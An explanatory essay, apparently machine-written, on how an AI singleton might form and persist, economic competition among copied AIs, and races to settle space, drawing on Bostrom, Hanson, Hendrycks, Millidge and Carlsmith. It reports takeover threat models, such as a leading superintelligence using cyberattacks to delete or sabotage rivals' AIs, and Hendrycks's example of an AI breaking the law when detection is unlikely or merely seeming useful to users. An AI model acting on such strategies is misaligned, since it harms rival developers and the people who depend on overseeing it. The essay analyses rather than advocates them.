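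On this estimate, AI research does not yet sustain itself, but the margin is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would make the true return even lower. But 9 per cent is an average over the whole period, and the return has probably been rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation also leaves out the money that better models earn, which pays for more chips and creates a second, slower loop.

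Full automation of AI research would not guarantee lasting acceleration. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has put the chance at 60 per cent that an AI able to build its own successor will exist by the end of 2028. Discoveries could still become harder more quickly than such an AI improves. The AI might also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the computing power, and AI reduces one of them to almost nothing. Overall efficiency doubles, but the other process then limits further gains. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

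*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number is how much a gain in AI capability helps later research, divided by the rate at which discoveries get harder. If it is above 1, each gain leads to larger gains in later development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effect fades. When both quantities are constant and improvements take effect immediately, the model reduces to the growth equation above, and the reproduction number passes 1 exactly when *k* does.

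Improvements take effect only after a company has trained and tested the next system. If the reproduction number is 2 and a development cycle takes six months, an extra gain in capability needs at least six months to double, however much the company spends. That is twice as long as a three-month lead. Burtsev also expects discoveries to become harder as researchers approach the limits of any one method. In his most extreme scenario, the step from AGI to superintelligence takes less than half a year instead of 72 years, but the reproduction number falls below 1 soon afterwards. He chose the inputs for illustration and does not offer the results as forecasts, but they show why a leader might have only a short time to turn its growing advantage into control.

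Rivals also learn from each other, and this can matter more than the value of *k*. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 for their own improvements and gain another 0.4 from every unit of improvement at the other. If the first company gains 1, then in the next cycle it gains 0.7 and its rival gains 0.4. In the cycle after that, they gain 0.65 and 0.56. The total gain per cycle rises from 1 to 1.1 and then 1.21, so progress sustains itself, although neither company could sustain it alone. But the first company's margin in each cycle shrinks from 1 to 0.3 and then 0.09. Similarly, in Burtsev's simulations, laboratories that share little slowly diverge, while sharing can improve the whole group's results. An intelligence explosion would therefore favour a singleton only if the leader could keep its discoveries to itself.

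### Turning a lead into control

Nobody knows how large a decisive lead would have to be. Millidge thinks the fastest option for a superintelligence would be a cyberattack on its competitors, either to delete their AIs or to add small faults to the systems they are training. Winning political power or buying up the world's computer chips would probably take longer than the lead lasted. But the defenders would have AIs that were nearly as good, and weaker rivals could unite against the leader.

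The type of progress also matters. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow tasks whose results are easy to check, such as writing software or proving theorems. A company could then be far ahead in AI research but only slightly ahead in manufacturing or war. They warn, however, that if the acceleration took hold, a small gap in technical skill could become a large gap in power. Neither they nor Millidge can say what ratio of capabilities would be enough for a singleton to form, so we cannot use the growth equation to predict whether one will.

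### Keeping the same aims for a million years

Suppose one agent does take control. Governments have rarely lasted more than a few centuries, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI could remove the usual reasons for their collapse. They begin with five views about the distant future:

- Humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years.
- Competition will make intelligent life spread through space and evolve towards whatever reproduces best.
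- Moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent beings to one higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
- It will never be possible to predict what intelligent beings will choose over the following thousand years.
- People can make society stable for millions or trillions of years, but in many different forms, and early events will determine which.

They defend the last view. By their definition, lock-in happens when the range of likely long-run outcomes narrows sharply, so a forecast that was impossible before lock-in might be easy afterwards. They argue that people with AGI could build an institution that keeps its aims for millions of years, but say little about whether anyone would. They consider the fourth view unlikely, but accept that someone could reasonably argue that one of the first three outcomes is probable.

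To have an even chance of lasting a million years, an institution needs a risk of collapse below about 1 in 1.4 million a year. Natural disasters alone might pose a larger risk to human civilisation. Finnveden and his co-authors cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the risk of a natural catastrophe from which humanity would never recover is about 1 in 10,000 this century. At that rate, the chance of surviving a million years is 37 per cent. They expect an AI institution to do much better, because germs would not harm it and it could store enough energy to outlast the years of darkness after an asteroid impact or a giant volcanic eruption.

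Most governments, however, have fallen because foreign armies invaded, successors changed course, or soldiers joined a rebellion. An institution that already dominated the world would have no foreign enemies. AIs do not age, so it would not need successors, and automated soldiers would not defect if they reliably shared its aims. It could also afford to watch everybody. In 2022, computers with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent. Finnveden and his co-authors expect AIs to become so cheap that they far outnumber people, so one AI could watch each person. They think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as the institution controlled powerful weapons and prevented unauthorised travel into space.

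The institution also needs a lasting record of its purpose. Written rules are a poor record, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest storing whole minds, such as digital copies of human brains or AIs that have talked with the founders in great detail about their wishes. Whenever a case was unclear, the institution could start a fresh copy and ask for its judgement.

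Computers can preserve such a mind for a very long time by comparing copies of it. Suppose a computer stores three copies of a yes-or-no answer, and each copy independently has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are. The chance that exactly two are wrong is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99, and the chance that all three are wrong is 0.01³, which add up to about 0.03 per cent. With five copies the chance is about 0.001 per cent, and each further pair reduces it by a factor of nearly thirty. If the institution regularly replaces the faulty copies, errors have little time to accumulate.

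A flaw that affects every copy at once, such as a mistake in their common design, would make them all give the same wrong answer, and voting would not correct it. If each decision also carries a 0.1 per cent chance of such a flaw, the chance of a wrong majority cannot fall below 0.1 per cent, even with a thousand copies. Over a thousand separate decisions, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one such failure. Copied minds are especially vulnerable to shared errors, because an argument that persuades one copy to abandon the founders' aims will probably persuade the others too.

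Finnveden and his co-authors recognise that error correction protects data but not the values of a mind that keeps learning. They propose often resetting AIs to an earlier state, giving copies the same facts in different orders to check whether they still agree, and having less informed copies check the more informed ones. If some argument kept changing the AIs' aims, the institution could keep them from encountering it. In the extreme case, it could stop work in philosophy, and then in technology. They are most confident that a civilisation could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so even if it stagnated completely. To last billions of years, it would have to leave before the Sun made Earth uninhabitable, so it could not stop developing technology too early. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years.

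Finnveden and his co-authors give one general reason to expect lock-in. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a permanent state, it will eventually enter one. The chance might fall over time, but if it fell to nearly zero and stayed there, something would have to be keeping it there, and they would count that as at least a minimal form of stability. The argument is fairly convincing, but it applies equally to every kind of permanent state, including extinction, so it does not favour a singleton.

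### Whether a singleton would fall apart

In 2023, an essayist in the magazine Palladium argued that every singleton would break up because no mind or government can fully unify itself. A ruler of the whole world would have to divide its work among departments, and each would start to pursue its own power, as armies and intelligence agencies do. A common enemy often holds such factions together, but a singleton has none. The essayist also argued that a singleton's aims would lose their meaning as the world changed. The essay's example is liberty, which was a clear ideal in 18th-century America and has become ambiguous, partly through its own success. In the essayist's view, mathematics cannot solve these problems. Gödel's incompleteness theorems and related results limit what a logical system can prove about itself, and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent many years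 looking for AI designs with provably stable values without finding one.

Some of this criticism applies to a stricter idea than Bostrom's. Bostrom (1998) wrote in an online discussion that a singleton "does not imply a unity of mind" and could contain many independent minds. His later definition also allows inhabitants to have conflicting goals, as in a liberal democracy. Departments within a singleton could compete for budgets forever without ending it, as long as none could break away or overthrow the agency at the top.

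The mathematical argument relies on Gödel's proof that a consistent system able to do basic arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. This does not mean that the system will make mistakes, or tell us how often. Engineers can make aircraft crashes very rare without proving that they will never happen, and a singleton likewise needs only a low risk of failure. But the required risk is so low, at 1 in 1.4 million a year, that nobody could confirm it by watching an institution for a few decades. Simulated tests would help, but some situations take so long to unfold that testers could not simulate them.

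The essayist's evidence for rivalry between departments comes from human institutions. Officials have careers and families of their own, while AI departments might all want the same thing, depending on how their designers built them. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that copies of a human brain could come into conflict, because each would care about its own happiness. They expect AIs with newly designed goals to be easier to unite, but this assumes a solution to the alignment problem, which nobody has found yet.

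The essayist's point about changing concepts is harder to answer. Learning can alter an AI's aims even when every computer works perfectly, and the surest remedy in *AGI and Lock-in* is to stop learning. A singleton can stop learning without being overtaken because it has no rivals, so one that stagnates could keep its aims for a very long time. The essayist has good reason to doubt that a singleton could keep its aims while exploring new ideas and spreading to other stars.

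### What the singleton would want

If a singleton formed and lasted, some predictions about the form of the world order would hold whatever the singleton's aims were. Great powers would not compete in arms races, and nobody would settle distant planets without the singleton's permission. But the content of that order, such as who is alive and how they live, would depend on those aims.

In 1998, Bostrom associated the singleton with global efficiency, but added that the hypothesis does not specify what it would be efficient for. Finnveden and his co-authors list several aims that an institution could preserve, including democratic decision-making, a ban on certain weapons, reverence for a particular religion, and the wishes of one group of people. Digital copies would preserve any of these aims equally well. An institution could even fix its procedures and leave its policies open, for example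 by protecting elections forever while letting voters decide everything else. Even if we knew that such an institution would last, we could not predict what its laws would be in a thousand years.

Predicting the content would require knowing which agent will win and what it will want. In the example with *k* = 2, a head start of about three months decides whose aims prevail. One delayed training run could therefore change the outcome for millions of years, and no general theory could predict that.

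Who wins would matter less if different winners eventually came to want the same things. Finnveden and his co-authors think every institution with serious philosophical ambitions might end up behaving in much the same way, for instance because there are moral truths that careful thinkers tend to discover. A forecaster could then perhaps predict what the winner would want by working out where such reflection leads. But the prediction would fail for any singleton that banned such reflection because it was afraid of changing its aims.

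## Natural selection among copied AIs

If no singleton forms, a forecaster may not need to know each AI's goals, because competition would determine which AIs survive, perhaps predictably. The economist Robin Hanson worked out the best-known version of this idea for copies of human minds, and other writers have extended it to AI in general. They argue that AIs able to copy themselves will keep doing so until each earns only what it costs to run, and that over many rounds of copying, traits that don't help an AI earn or reproduce will disappear.

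### Copying until wages fall

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagined that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer before anyone can write a human-level AI from scratch. He called such a model an upload, and later an emulation, or "em". An upload could do a person's job, and anyone with a spare computer could copy it. The copy could start work at once, with no childhood or schooling.

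His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She agrees to be copied if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, and the copy can borrow the money for its own computer and repay the loan from its wages. As long as contract lawyers earn more than the lowest wage she would accept, she has a reason to make another copy.

Suppose a copy costs $1 an hour to run, and the *n*th copy adds 1,000/*n* dollars an hour to the economy's output, because the first copies take the most valuable work. Since the copies are interchangeable, employers pay each only what the last one adds.

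| Copies | Hourly wage of each | Total output per hour | Left for owners of everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | $2,929 | $1,929 |
| 100 | $10 | $5,187 | $4,187 |
| 1,000 | $1 | $7,485 | $6,485 |

Copying stops at 1,000, where the wage equals the running cost. Economists call such a population Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that population growth would keep human wages near subsistence. Better technology increases the number of copies but does not make any of them better off. If it doubles what each copy adds, the population rises to 2,000 and the wage returns to $1. If instead it cuts the running cost to ten cents, the population rises to 10,000 and each copy earns ten cents.

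The economy as a whole grows richer, and Hanson argued that people who owned shares or land could gain even as their wages collapsed. *What the Future Holds*, a blog post about a later conversation with him, reports that he expects most of our descendants to live near subsistence, though the tiny fraction who are still biological humans might live well.

Hanson gave Gizmodo a fuller formula, in which the wage for a job falls to the sum of the hardware cost, the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra pay it takes to get two productive ems to compete for the work. If training a lawyer costs $100,000 and each copy works 10,000 hours, training adds $1 an hour to the wage with ten copies and one cent with 1,000.

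Competition is important to this argument because the copies gain nothing as a group by multiplying. In every row of the table, they earn $1,000 an hour in total. After running costs, ten copies keep $990 and a thousand keep nothing. A lineage (an AI and all the copies descended from it) that controlled the whole profession would therefore stop copying early, unless it also owned the businesses that profit from cheap labour. Hanson assumes that enough uploads are willing to copy themselves that they cannot conspire to keep wages high.

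According to an Econlib discussion of Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, Malthus's forecast failed badly for people, but his model fits minds that anyone can copy like software. Hanson noted that wealth per person had risen for a few centuries. He expected that economic growth, if it kept accelerating, would soon outpace the fastest rate at which people can have children. Uploads could multiply as fast as factories could build computers, so their numbers could keep up with the economy.

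### Faster lineages take over

Low wages also select for uploads willing to accept them. If some uploads will work for $1 and others insist on $2, the second group finds no work once the wage falls below $2. Hanson expected that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job, and that lenders would speed up this selection by seeking out people willing to work hard for little.

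Suppose one lineage spends all its spare income on growth and expands by 10 per cent a year. Another starts at the same size but spends a little on leisure and expands by 9 per cent. After *t* years, the first is (1.10/1.09)*ᵗ* times as large as the second, which is about 2.5 times after a century and about 9,000 times after a millennium.

While there is room to grow, the slower lineage still does well in absolute terms, and would be about 5,500 times its original size after a century. But the Earth receives only roughly 9,000 times as much solar power as humanity uses, so AIs that started at humanity's current power use would need all of it after about 95 years of 10 per cent growth. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* names land and energy as the likely long-run constraints, because investment cannot create more of them. Settling space would postpone the limit, and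 might favour AIs that did nothing but expand.

Once resources are capped, one lineage can grow only if another shrinks. Suppose there is enough power for a million copies, split evenly between the two lineages. Both still produce new copies at their old rates, but every year the same proportion of each shuts down for lack of power. The slower lineage has about 286,000 copies left after a century and about 110 after a millennium. It loses its last copy after roughly 1,500 years.

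It could happen much sooner, because replacing the program on an existing computer takes much less time than building a new computer. If each round of copying took a day instead of a year, the same 1,500 rounds would take about four years.

In Hanson's account, selection among uploads favours the highest long-run return, including the return on training and on any leisure that makes an upload more productive. It removes "frills" that reduce that return. Uploads who copied themselves just because they liked company would multiply quickly at first, then lose out to those who invested better. He guessed that successful uploads would think of a copy's death as little worse than forgetting a drunken party, because that attitude would let them take profitable gambles that others refused. They would also rarely raise children, since a copy of a skilled adult would be a better investment.

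Econlib (2016) used this selection argument against Hanson. He predicted much of ems' social life by analogy with ordinary people, but employers would copy only a few hand-picked people. Most ems might then be humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, unlike the people in his analogies. The objection does not challenge the wage forecast, but it shows how little we can infer from it about how the copies would live. Much would also depend on who was uploaded first. Hanson thought early uploads might keep a lasting advantage through experience. If so, one volunteer's harmless quirk could spread to billions of minds.

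### What competition might remove

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asked what people would lose if this selection went on long enough. Uploads might hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs, until nothing conscious remained. Or they might stay conscious but give up humour, love, games and art, because agents that only worked would outcompete agents that spent time on these things. Either way, a civilisation could be highly productive and contain nobody whose life was worth living. Bostrom recognised that showy behaviour that uses a lot of resources can survive in nature because it proves an animal's fitness to mates and allies. AIs that could inspect each other's code would have less need for such proof. He thought only a singleton could reliably steer evolution away from such an outcome.

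*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) describes the same process in ordinary life. In one example, rats reach an island full of food and spend their spare time making art. Their numbers grow until the island can feed no more of them. One group then gives up art to search for food, and fewer of its members die, so after some generations no rat makes art. The rats have gained nothing by giving it up, because the island still feeds only as many as before.

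Alexander calls such situations multipolar traps. Spare resources, physical limits and coordination can all hold them back, but he argues that technology will weaken these restraints. For instance, a factory owner has to let human workers sleep but can run a computer all night. Fast copying would also use up spare resources quickly.

The essay *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95 per cent selfish. This may well be true of people, whose dispositions change slowly. But if selfish AIs grew by 10 per cent a year, AIs that gave away a twentieth of what they would otherwise reinvest would grow by 9.5 per cent. They would fall behind by a factor of only 1.6 in a century, but by a factor of 95 in a millennium. To keep up for that long, they would need to get something in return for their generosity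 or have some way to stop selfish AIs from multiplying.

### Whether selection applies to AIs

Hanson's uploads begin as people, but Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection would act on AIs of any design. He relies on three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require DNA, so AIs meet them if companies use different models, build new models from old ones, and imitate those that sell.

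Hendrycks points to the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*W*

Here *z* is an individual's value for the trait, *w* is how many successors it has, *W* is the average of *w*, and Δ*z* is how far its successors' value differs from its own. Cov stands for covariance and E for the average over all individuals. The covariance term measures whether individuals with more of the trait have more successors. The other term measures how faithfully individuals pass the trait on.

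In the example of the two lineages, *z* is 1 for the AIs that only work (the pure workers) and 0 for those that also enjoy some leisure. When the lineages are equally large, the covariance is 0.0025 and the average growth factor is 1.095, so the pure workers' share rises by 0.23 percentage points in a year if all copies are exact. If instead 0.45 per cent of the pure workers' copies come to enjoy leisure each year, this cancels the gain and the population stays half and half. If more than 0.91 per cent do, the pure workers eventually die out even though they reproduce faster.

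Competition therefore removes a frill only when copies keep their originals' aims closely enough. Hanson mentions the Hutterites, a religious community that averaged nine children per family for a century. If seven of every nine had left, the community would not have grown. Software can duplicate itself almost perfectly, so AIs could pass on their aims much more reliably than the Hutterites did, though they may do worse when they design a new kind of successor.

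Hendrycks expects selfishness to spread among AIs. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whatever the AI intends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and counts an AI as selfish if it helps people build smarter AIs that they understand less well. Hendrycks says that an AI that takes over someone's job is often behaving selfishly too. Under this broad definition, selfish AIs could spread without any of them being hostile to people.

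He also gives a more worrying example. One company tells its AI never to break the law, while another's AI breaks the law whenever it expects to profit. Suppose each offence earns 10 and the fine is 100. The chance of detection is 5 per cent in half of cases and 35 per cent in the other half. An AI that always broke the law would lose 10 per offence on average. An AI that can tell the cases apart breaks the law only in the safer half, gains an average of 5 per offence and outcompetes the law-abiding AI. A fine above 200 would remove this advantage, so regulators can change what selection favours if they know how often offenders escape.

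People currently choose which AIs to copy, much as breeders choose dogs. Hendrycks agrees that being useful helps an AI spread, but so does seeming useful, and users may not be able to tell the difference. He expects them to check an AI's work less as months pass without an obvious mistake. He also notes that developers moved from programs whose rules they could read, such as Deep Blue, to neural networks, which they understand far less well. This shows that developers accepted less transparency in return for better performance, but it is weaker evidence that AIs will become selfish, because the developers were still selecting systems for their own purposes.

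### Variety and cooperation under competition

Millidge doubts that harsh competition removes everything else, citing the variety of plankton and bacteria. One reason for that variety is diminishing returns, since each further improvement in one ability brings less benefit than the last. Energy used for one ability is also unavailable for another, which favours specialists. And every new species creates openings for others, such as bacteria that live on its waste. Biologists call this niche construction.

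The reason Millidge stresses most is frequency-dependent selection, which makes a type less successful as it becomes common. It can change the forecast for the two lineages. Suppose the faster one grows by 10 per cent a year when it is rare, but its growth falls steadily to 8 per cent as it approaches the whole population, while the other always grows by 9 per cent. When each makes up half the population, both grow by 9 per cent, and their shares settle there. If the faster lineage's growth fell only to 9.5 per cent, it would still outgrow the slower one, which would die out. The two can coexist only if the faster lineage loses more than its initial one-point advantage as it becomes common.

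AIs might well face such a penalty. If most computers ran the same model, an attacker who found one flaw could exploit all of them, and rivals would have good reason to specialise in beating it. Hendrycks similarly notes that farmers plant different seeds so that one disease cannot destroy a whole field.

But plankton are diverse and still live at subsistence, so this argument does not refute Hanson's wage forecast. A great variety of AIs might also include none that people would value. Millidge therefore adds that competition can produce good values. A group that works together can defeat individuals who fight alone, so evolution rewards affection and loyalty. Anger leads people to punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who grows too powerful. Many other mammals have similar drives, and cooperation has evolved independently many times. Millidge argues that human values evolved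 under Malthusian competition, so such competition cannot always destroy them. He is less hopeful about spare resources, which he thinks mostly allow creatures to drift at random.

He expects cooperative values to evolve only under certain conditions:

| Condition | Why it helps | What Millidge expects of AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Similar power | A coalition can restrain any one member | Gaps in ability might become too large |
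| Dealings that benefit both sides | Trade pays better than fighting | AIs with one fixed goal each might have little to trade |
| Ways to prevent cheating | Honesty and loyalty evolve to hold cheats back | Mind-reading might make cheating impossible, and these values unnecessary |
| Memory and reputation | Cheats lose future partners | AIs might remember far more than people do |
| Good communication | Partners can make and adjust plans | AIs might exchange thoughts directly |
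| Limited computation | General rules are cheaper than judging each case | AIs might calculate every case instead |

AIs could thus cooperate better than people in some respects and still not develop anything like human values. Millidge distinguishes an AI that is stronger than any single rival from one that is stronger than all its rivals combined. An AI with three times the power of each of nine rivals is still much weaker than the nine together. If it had ten times the power of each, the nine together could no longer restrain it.

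The last row is the most troubling. A person who can't estimate the chance of getting caught is better off following the rule "don't steal", and may come to value honesty for its own sake. The law-breaking AI in Hendrycks's example can estimate that chance, so it doesn't need the rule. Some readers of Millidge's talk objected on similar grounds that he had explained useful cooperation rather than friendship, since an ally who cooperates only because it benefits will stop when it no longer does.

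They also pointed out that AIs could cooperate with one another and leave people out. Humans cooperate on a vast scale, but this has done little for most of the animals they live among. Millidge agreed that cooperation among AIs need not involve humans, and that competition does not reliably produce good outcomes. Hendrycks argued that the mechanisms behind altruism in nature are unlikely to protect people from AIs and may even backfire.

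### Whether values can escape competition

Some researchers expect that competition will eventually stop affecting which values spread. An AI that loved art could see that making art would slow its growth, so it could copy the strategy of a pure competitor and make its art later. The strategy-stealing assumption is that agents with good values can always do this. If it holds, both lineages grow at the same rate, say 10 per cent a year, and keep their initial shares. The values of the first generation of AIs would then shape everything that followed.

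But the art lover must also make sure that its successors still love art when the time comes. Exact copies would, but a lineage that never improved its design would fall behind, and checking the aims of each new design takes time and computing power. An AI that doesn't care about its successors' aims can skip the checks. If the checks slow growth by one percentage point, the art lover again grows at 9 per cent, and the earlier arithmetic applies. Colonial history is a loose parallel. Countries often lost control of the colonies they founded, but those colonies spread their founders' languages and customs across continents.

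It is also unclear when the art lover could stop saving. As long as it has rivals, spending on art lets them gain on it. It may have to wait until the competition ends, either through a treaty that binds them all or through a singleton.

Some values could survive without such protection because they help the AIs that hold them grow faster. Suppose verifying an AI's honesty lowers its annual growth by one percentage point, but honest AIs can borrow more cheaply, which adds 1.5 points. They would grow by 10.5 per cent a year and gradually displace careless rivals growing by 10 per cent. This might preserve honesty even if it did not help preserve art.

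The dispute therefore depends on quantities that researchers could in principle measure: how much a value slows or speeds growth, how often redesigned successors lose it, how many resources it takes to check them, and how quickly a type loses its advantage as it becomes common. Experimenters could let AIs design several generations of successors and record which aims change, or compare the profits of AI agents that follow strict rules with those of agents that don't.

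A forecaster looking a millennium ahead would need to measure growth rates to within a tenth of a percentage point. Over that time, a gap of one point makes one lineage about 9,000 times larger than the other, while a gap of a tenth of a point makes it only about 2.5 times larger. These rates cannot be measured yet because no lineage of AIs designs its own successors without human help.

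## A race to settle space

Earth's sunlight and land limit how far competing AIs can grow, unless they can build spacecraft. Sandberg (2018) estimates in *Space races* that about 10²² stars are within reach. Because the universe is expanding, no ship can reach galaxies that are now more than about 15 billion light years away. Nearly all the resources anyone could ever use still lie outside the solar system, so the values of whoever settles space will matter most in the longest run.

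### Settlement as a wildfire

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, tried to predict how settlers would behave without knowing what they wanted. He imagined spacecraft, which he called seeds, that land at a star or another place with resources and build a colony, which then launches more seeds. He assumed that colonies differ in their values and decide for themselves, that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty system, and that whoever lands first keeps it. He also assumed that settlement has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

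Selection then favours speed above everything else. Suppose a colony at the front launches 1,000 seeds and two survive to found colonies, so the number of its descendants doubles at every step. Another colony launches earlier, with only 500 seeds, and one survives. That is enough to replace the colony, and its descendants pull ahead. Selection keeps favouring earlier launches until each colony at the very front has one successor on average, however many seeds it launches.

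The seeds would also be very tough. If the danger per light year is constant and one ordinary seed in a million survives the trip, a seed that faces half the danger survives one time in a thousand. A colony could therefore use up to a thousand times as many resources to build each tougher seed.

Most settled space lies far behind the front. Hanson expected colonies there to inherit the urge to expand quickly, and so to chase the front instead of building anything lasting. He predicted that they would leave a great deal unused, because resources that take a long time to exploit do not help anyone keep up. He compared the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. More patient settlers might follow in a slower wave and use what was left, but Hanson did not work out this possibility. His model therefore predicts who leads the expansion but not who ends up with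 most of the resources.

Sandberg points out that this selection needs many generations. Each stop gives faster variants a chance to get ahead. Over a billion light years, ships that travel 10 light years at a time stop a hundred million times, while ships that travel 100 million light years at a time stop only ten times.

He also finds that travelling fast need not waste much. Suppose a civilisation can turn matter entirely into energy. If it builds probes from a fraction *f* of its matter and uses the rest to accelerate them, they travel at √(1 − *f*²) times the speed of light. Using half the matter as fuel gives 87 per cent of light speed, and using nine tenths gives 99.5 per cent, so extra fuel soon adds very little speed. Sandberg still warns that groups which lose contact before agreeing on rules could waste a great deal. Computers could do far more with the same energy once the universe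 is colder, and he cites an estimate that using resources too early could reduce the total computation by a factor of 10³⁰.

### Rivals who would agree and rivals who would not

Hanson (2008) later wrote that the character of these settlers would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. But some competitors might have no reason to coordinate. In "Can Goodness Compete?", a July 2025 talk in San Francisco, Carlsmith distinguished two problems. Competition sometimes leaves every party worse off than it needs to be, but sometimes bad values have an advantage and their holders are happy with the result. He thinks Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* does not separate these problems clearly enough.

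Suppose two sides, A and B, can reach 200 star systems. Each can travel at normal speed, or go faster by burning 40 per cent of the resources it claims. If they travel at the same speed, each claims 100 systems. If only one goes faster, it claims all 200.

| Choices | Systems claimed | Systems' worth of resources left |
|---|---|---|
| Neither burns | 100 each | 100 each |
| Both burn | 100 each | 60 each |
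| Only A burns | A 200, B 0 | A 120, B 0 |

If both sides want resources to use, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, which an enforceable agreement would solve.

Now suppose A wants only to expand and consume. Carlsmith calls such competitors locusts. A locust cares about the middle column, where it gets 100 systems with or without the agreement and 200 if it cheats.

B could still offer A a deal in which neither burns resources, A gets 110 systems, and B keeps 90 systems' worth of resources instead of 60. That would work if A cared only about the number of systems. But Carlsmith's locusts want to burn resources as fast as possible, so slowing down would itself be a loss to them. Only a rival with rather peculiar aims would reject every deal, and Carlsmith admits that it is "a little cheat-sy" to choose the rival's values to suit the argument. He also suggests that competition might gradually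 push agents towards such aims, because an agent that starts to value growth for its own sake may gain an edge over one that values growth only as a means.

### Copying a competitor's strategy

If the strategy-stealing assumption held and agents with better values could expand as well as the locusts, they would not need the locusts' agreement. Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, considers people and an AI whose aims they do not share. The assumption is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use a similar strategy to gain about as much "flexible influence", which they could later use for any purpose.

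This seems plausible for spacecraft. A ship needs engines, fuel, shielding, machines for building more ships, and a large store of knowledge. Instructions to create happy lives once the race is over would add almost nothing to its weight, so they would hardly slow it down.

The assumption fails when copying a strategy destroys what the copier wanted. In Carlsmith's example, a locust arrives in a new galaxy and burns it to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. A rival could do the same, but would then have no galaxy left to use. He lists several other ways the assumption could fail:

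- Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal.
- The winning strategy may involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, which good agents are trying to prevent.
- Good agents may have something fragile to protect, such as human bodies.
- Rivals that do not care what their successors value can save the cost of preventing value drift.
- Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion than others.
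- Rivals may gain by acting without reflection or caution, even if they would regret it had they thought longer.

A delay for reflection matters less the farther away the destination is. Sandberg calculates that a ship bound for a destination a billion light years away can leave a year late and still arrive first if it is faster by roughly one part in a billion, which a civilisation could easily achieve. At half the speed of light, a trip of 10 light years takes 20 years, and making up for a year's delay would require about 5 per cent more speed. Haste therefore matters most for nearby stars, but whoever reaches them could use their energy for later trips.

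Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's post, raised a different problem: people misjudge what they want and how to get it, and an AI that respects their mistakes will do worse than one that pursues its aims without error. Christiano replied that people could leave the strategy to their AI, telling it only to gain influence and keep them in control of that influence. He accepted that people might still not use this strategy, either because they did not care about the distant future or because handing their resources to AIs with other aims seemed a good idea at the time.

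### What a 1 per cent advantage is worth

Suppose locusts travel 1 per cent faster because they burn resources that others would keep. If we ignore the expansion of the universe, the slower side's losses depend on where the two sides start and what rules they follow.

If both sides leave the same star at the same time and the first to arrive keeps each system, the faster side takes every new system. For example, it reaches a star 1,000 light years away in 1,980 years, while the slower side takes 2,000. Even a tiny speed advantage would be enough, unless accidents along the way outweighed it.

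The result is very different if each side may settle only its own half of the sky. Each side then fills half a ball, whose volume grows with the cube of that side's speed, so a side that is 1 per cent faster settles 1.01³, or about 1.03, times as much space as the other. The same rule explains why Hanson wrote that a wave moving at 79 per cent of another's speed would cover about half the volume.

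If the two sides instead start at the same time from stars a distance *D* apart, with no sectors, the slower side reaches a point first when the faster side has more than 1.01 times as far to travel. These points form a ball with a radius of 1.01*D*/(1.01² − 1), or about 50*D*, and the faster side gets everything outside it. The ball extends only about half of *D* towards the faster side's star, but 100*D* in the opposite direction.

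If the starting points are 10 light years apart, the slower side's ball is about 500 light years in radius, which is tiny in a galaxy 100,000 light years across. If they are a billion light years apart, the ball is larger than the region any ship could ever reach, so the difference in speed hardly matters. A smaller difference in speed also helps the slower side. If the reachable universe were a fixed ball 15 billion light years in radius and the starting points were 10 light years apart, a difference of one part in three billion would leave the slower side about 31 per cent of that universe. The weight of a few extra instructions might well slow a ship by less than that.

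Rival AIs that arose on Earth would start from nearly the same place. Sandberg concludes that in this case the group with more resources completely shuts out the other, provided each knows what the other is doing. The richer group can send the same probes to the same stars and use its extra resources to make them faster. The weaker group's best hope is surprise, but it might also benefit if interstellar dust, which damages fast ships, set a top speed that both could reach, because arriving first would then depend partly on luck.

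A head start in resources may also be less decisive than it looks. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources heads straight for a destination 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. Its poorer rival would take 361 years to go directly, but arrives after 214 years if it first settles nearby systems and pools their energy for a faster trip. The richer group could have won by doing the same, so the rival's win depends on the richer group making a mistake.

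The starting arrangement also determines how much of its resources a side should burn for speed. With exclusive sectors, 1 per cent more speed gains a side about 3 per cent more space, so a side that wants to use its resources should burn slightly less than 3 per cent of them to get it. If both sides start from the same place without sectors, the slower one gets nothing, so a side should burn almost everything to avoid being slower. Property rights would therefore remove most of the locusts' advantage, but only if somebody enforced them against the locusts.

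### Holding what one has claimed

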